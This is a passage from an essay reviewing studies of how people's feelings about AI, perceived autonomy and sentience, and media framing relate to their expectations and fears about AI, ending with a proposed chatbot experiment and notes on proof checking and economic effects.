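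This counts against the idea that people who feel more about AI, or see more of a mind in it, expect more upheaval, at least disastrous upheaval. They could still expect a larger change for the better, since the questions about threat covered only harm. The measure of mind is also an odd mixture that includes seeking power, being friendly with humans and upholding human values. Someone who thinks LLMs are friendly and have good values will score high on it, and has an obvious reason not to feel threatened.

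*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separated autonomy from sentience. 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In some versions, Corion was autonomous. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. In others, it was sentient and enjoyed the breeze. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be to themselves, other Americans and future generations.

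Describing Corion as autonomous raised these ratings in all three experiments that tested it, by about half a point out of seven in the first and by less in the largest. Describing it as sentient raised them by about half a point in one experiment but had no effect in two larger ones. The sentience results probably differ because people inferred autonomy from sentience when the text didn't mention autonomy. That was the case in the experiment where sentience raised the ratings, and people who read that Corion had feelings also rated it 37 points out of 100 more autonomous. In the other two, the text told everyone whether Corion was autonomous, and describing it as having feelings didn't make AI seem more dangerous.

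People therefore seem to worry more about an AI that acts on its own than about one that feels. This matters for the argument that emotional responses inflate expectations, because users of companion chatbots differ from others mainly in thinking their chatbot can feel. If that belief doesn't make AI seem more threatening, it is not obvious why it would make AI seem more transformative. But the effects of autonomy were small, and reading a page about an imaginary assistant is very different from living with a companion chatbot for a year.

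### Humanlike language and alarming articles

Freire and colleagues argue that describing AI systems as autonomous minds can encourage both grand expectations and catastrophic fears. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the wording alone has this effect. They gave 718 Americans articles about either LLMs or systems that recommend films and products. Half the articles used humanlike language, such as saying nobody understands how LLMs "think", while the others referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

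The wording made little or no difference to whether people thought that AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, that humans might lose control of it, or that it was good for society. A single reading session can't rule out a slow effect from years of such language. But the result is consistent with Stone's finding that humanlike wording in a news story didn't make people see more of a mind in LLMs.

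Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought much less favourably of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, Hou and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the results were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not.

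Yet the same articles didn't change how far people expected AI to replace human work. The results were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect on this expectation than if they had one. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. The articles evidently made people think worse of AI without making them expect it to take over more jobs. This is one of the few results that separate people's opinion of AI from their expectations about jobs, but it is only a modest test because the articles were about catastrophe rather than employment. The researchers also didn't measure fear, so they can't say whether people changed their minds out of fear or because the arguments convinced them.

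### What experts and the public expect

People who work in AI are much more optimistic about it than the general public is. In a Pew Research Center survey described in *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. About half the public were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 15 per cent of the experts were.

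The question was whether AI's effect would be good, so the answers don't show whether people who understand AI expect a larger effect. Experts also earn their living from AI, and people who think a technology is harmful are less likely to make a career of it.

The gap sometimes disappeared when researchers asked for forecasts instead. In a 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public both gave a median of 2050 for the year by which AI would have an even chance of having subjective experience. In Manoli and colleagues' study, the Replika and ChatGPT users who expected AI to become sentient also gave the same median date, although Replika users were much more likely to think that some AI was already sentient.

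The way researchers ask when sentient AI will arrive seems to affect the answers more than who responds. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the American public expects sentient AI within two to five years, decades sooner than the 2050 estimate from another survey. The Sentience Institute asks people to guess when it will arrive and excludes those who say never, while the other survey asked for the date that matched a given probability. A 20-year difference between the two surveys is therefore poor evidence that one group is more excited than another.

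The American public also expects artificial general intelligence, and even superintelligence, within two to five years. Few of these people can have got the idea from a relationship with a chatbot. In the institute's 2024 survey, only 29 per cent said they had ever had a conversation with an AI or robot, and 48 per cent reported none of the experiences with AI that it asked about, which included talking about AI with a friend. Their expectations may come from the news or films.

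The survey's researchers also put the same questions to a second group, recruited through Prolific, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 per cent of them. The Prolific group had more experience with AI, saw less of a mind in it and felt less threatened by it, and differences remained after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. The study of awe, the Corion experiments and Hou and colleagues' experiment all used Prolific, so their averages probably don't describe the American public, though comparisons between people within those studies may still be sound.

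More Americans now use chatbots, but they have not become more hopeful about AI. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share who had used one rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026. In the 2026 survey, only 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society, while 40 per cent expected it to be bad. People were a little less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, which 23 per cent expected to be positive and 31 per cent negative. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports that young adults were more sceptical than older people, who were more often unsure.

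These surveys show no sign that optimism about AI grew as chatbot use spread. It should have grown if using a chatbot generally led people to feel good about AI and then to expect great things from it. The surveys can't show what happened to the small share of users who grew attached to a chatbot.

### How to test the claim

Researchers could start with the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, in which the same 1,099 people reported how much awe and compassion they felt towards AI, how much of a mind they saw in LLMs, and when they expected AI with general intelligence. The data are public, so anyone could check whether people who felt more gave earlier dates, and whether awe and compassion had different effects.

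A correlation would not show whether the feeling came first, so the next step would be an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of new users to a warm version of a chatbot and half to a cool version of the same model for six months. Within each half, some people would use the chatbot for personal conversation and others would learn to give it long, difficult tasks. This would separate the effect of the chatbot's manner from the effect of seeing what it can do.

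The researchers would have to measure affection, awe and fear separately, along with how much people think the chatbot can feel and how well they think it can plan. People's reports of their own affection may be unreliable, so it would help to observe what they do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who had used an AI for a month learned that its servers were about to shut down, and could either say goodbye to it or finish the study at once.

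Researchers would also need better questions about change. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of 1,026 Swedes, asked whether AI would lead to particular developments in six areas, and how soon. Questions like these measure how much change people expect without asking whether they would like it. A new study could add forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as what share of certain tasks AI will be doing at a participant's workplace.

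Such forecasts are essential because higher expectations aren't necessarily inflated. If people with the warm chatbot predicted more change than people with the cool one, the accuracy of their predictions would show whether feeling had distorted their judgment or improved it.

The experiment would need about 400 people to finish in each group, one using the warm version of the chatbot and the other the cool version, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the groups. It would need many more to detect whether the chatbot's manner matters more for personal conversation than for work.

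### Evidence that doesn't depend on feelings

None of this research can show how transformative AI really is. That requires evidence that doesn't depend on the feelings of the person examining it, and the clearest example comes from mathematics. When someone writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer program can check every step. AI has now produced important proofs that pass this check, which shows that it can do some of the hardest work in mathematics.

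AI now writes a large share of the code at leading AI laboratories. That share is good evidence that AI has changed how programmers work, but it overstates how much of the work AI does. Engineers also decide what to build and check the results, and a program with twice as many lines isn't necessarily twice as useful.

AI's measured effects on whole economies are small so far. Even an impressive AI system can have a small effect, because the gain to an economy depends on how much of its work AI speeds up. If AI saves a quarter of the time people spend on certain tasks, and those tasks account for 4 per cent of all paid work, it saves 1 per cent of total working time, however astonishing the program seems to its users. The saving will grow if AI takes on more kinds of work and firms reorganise to use it, which could take years.
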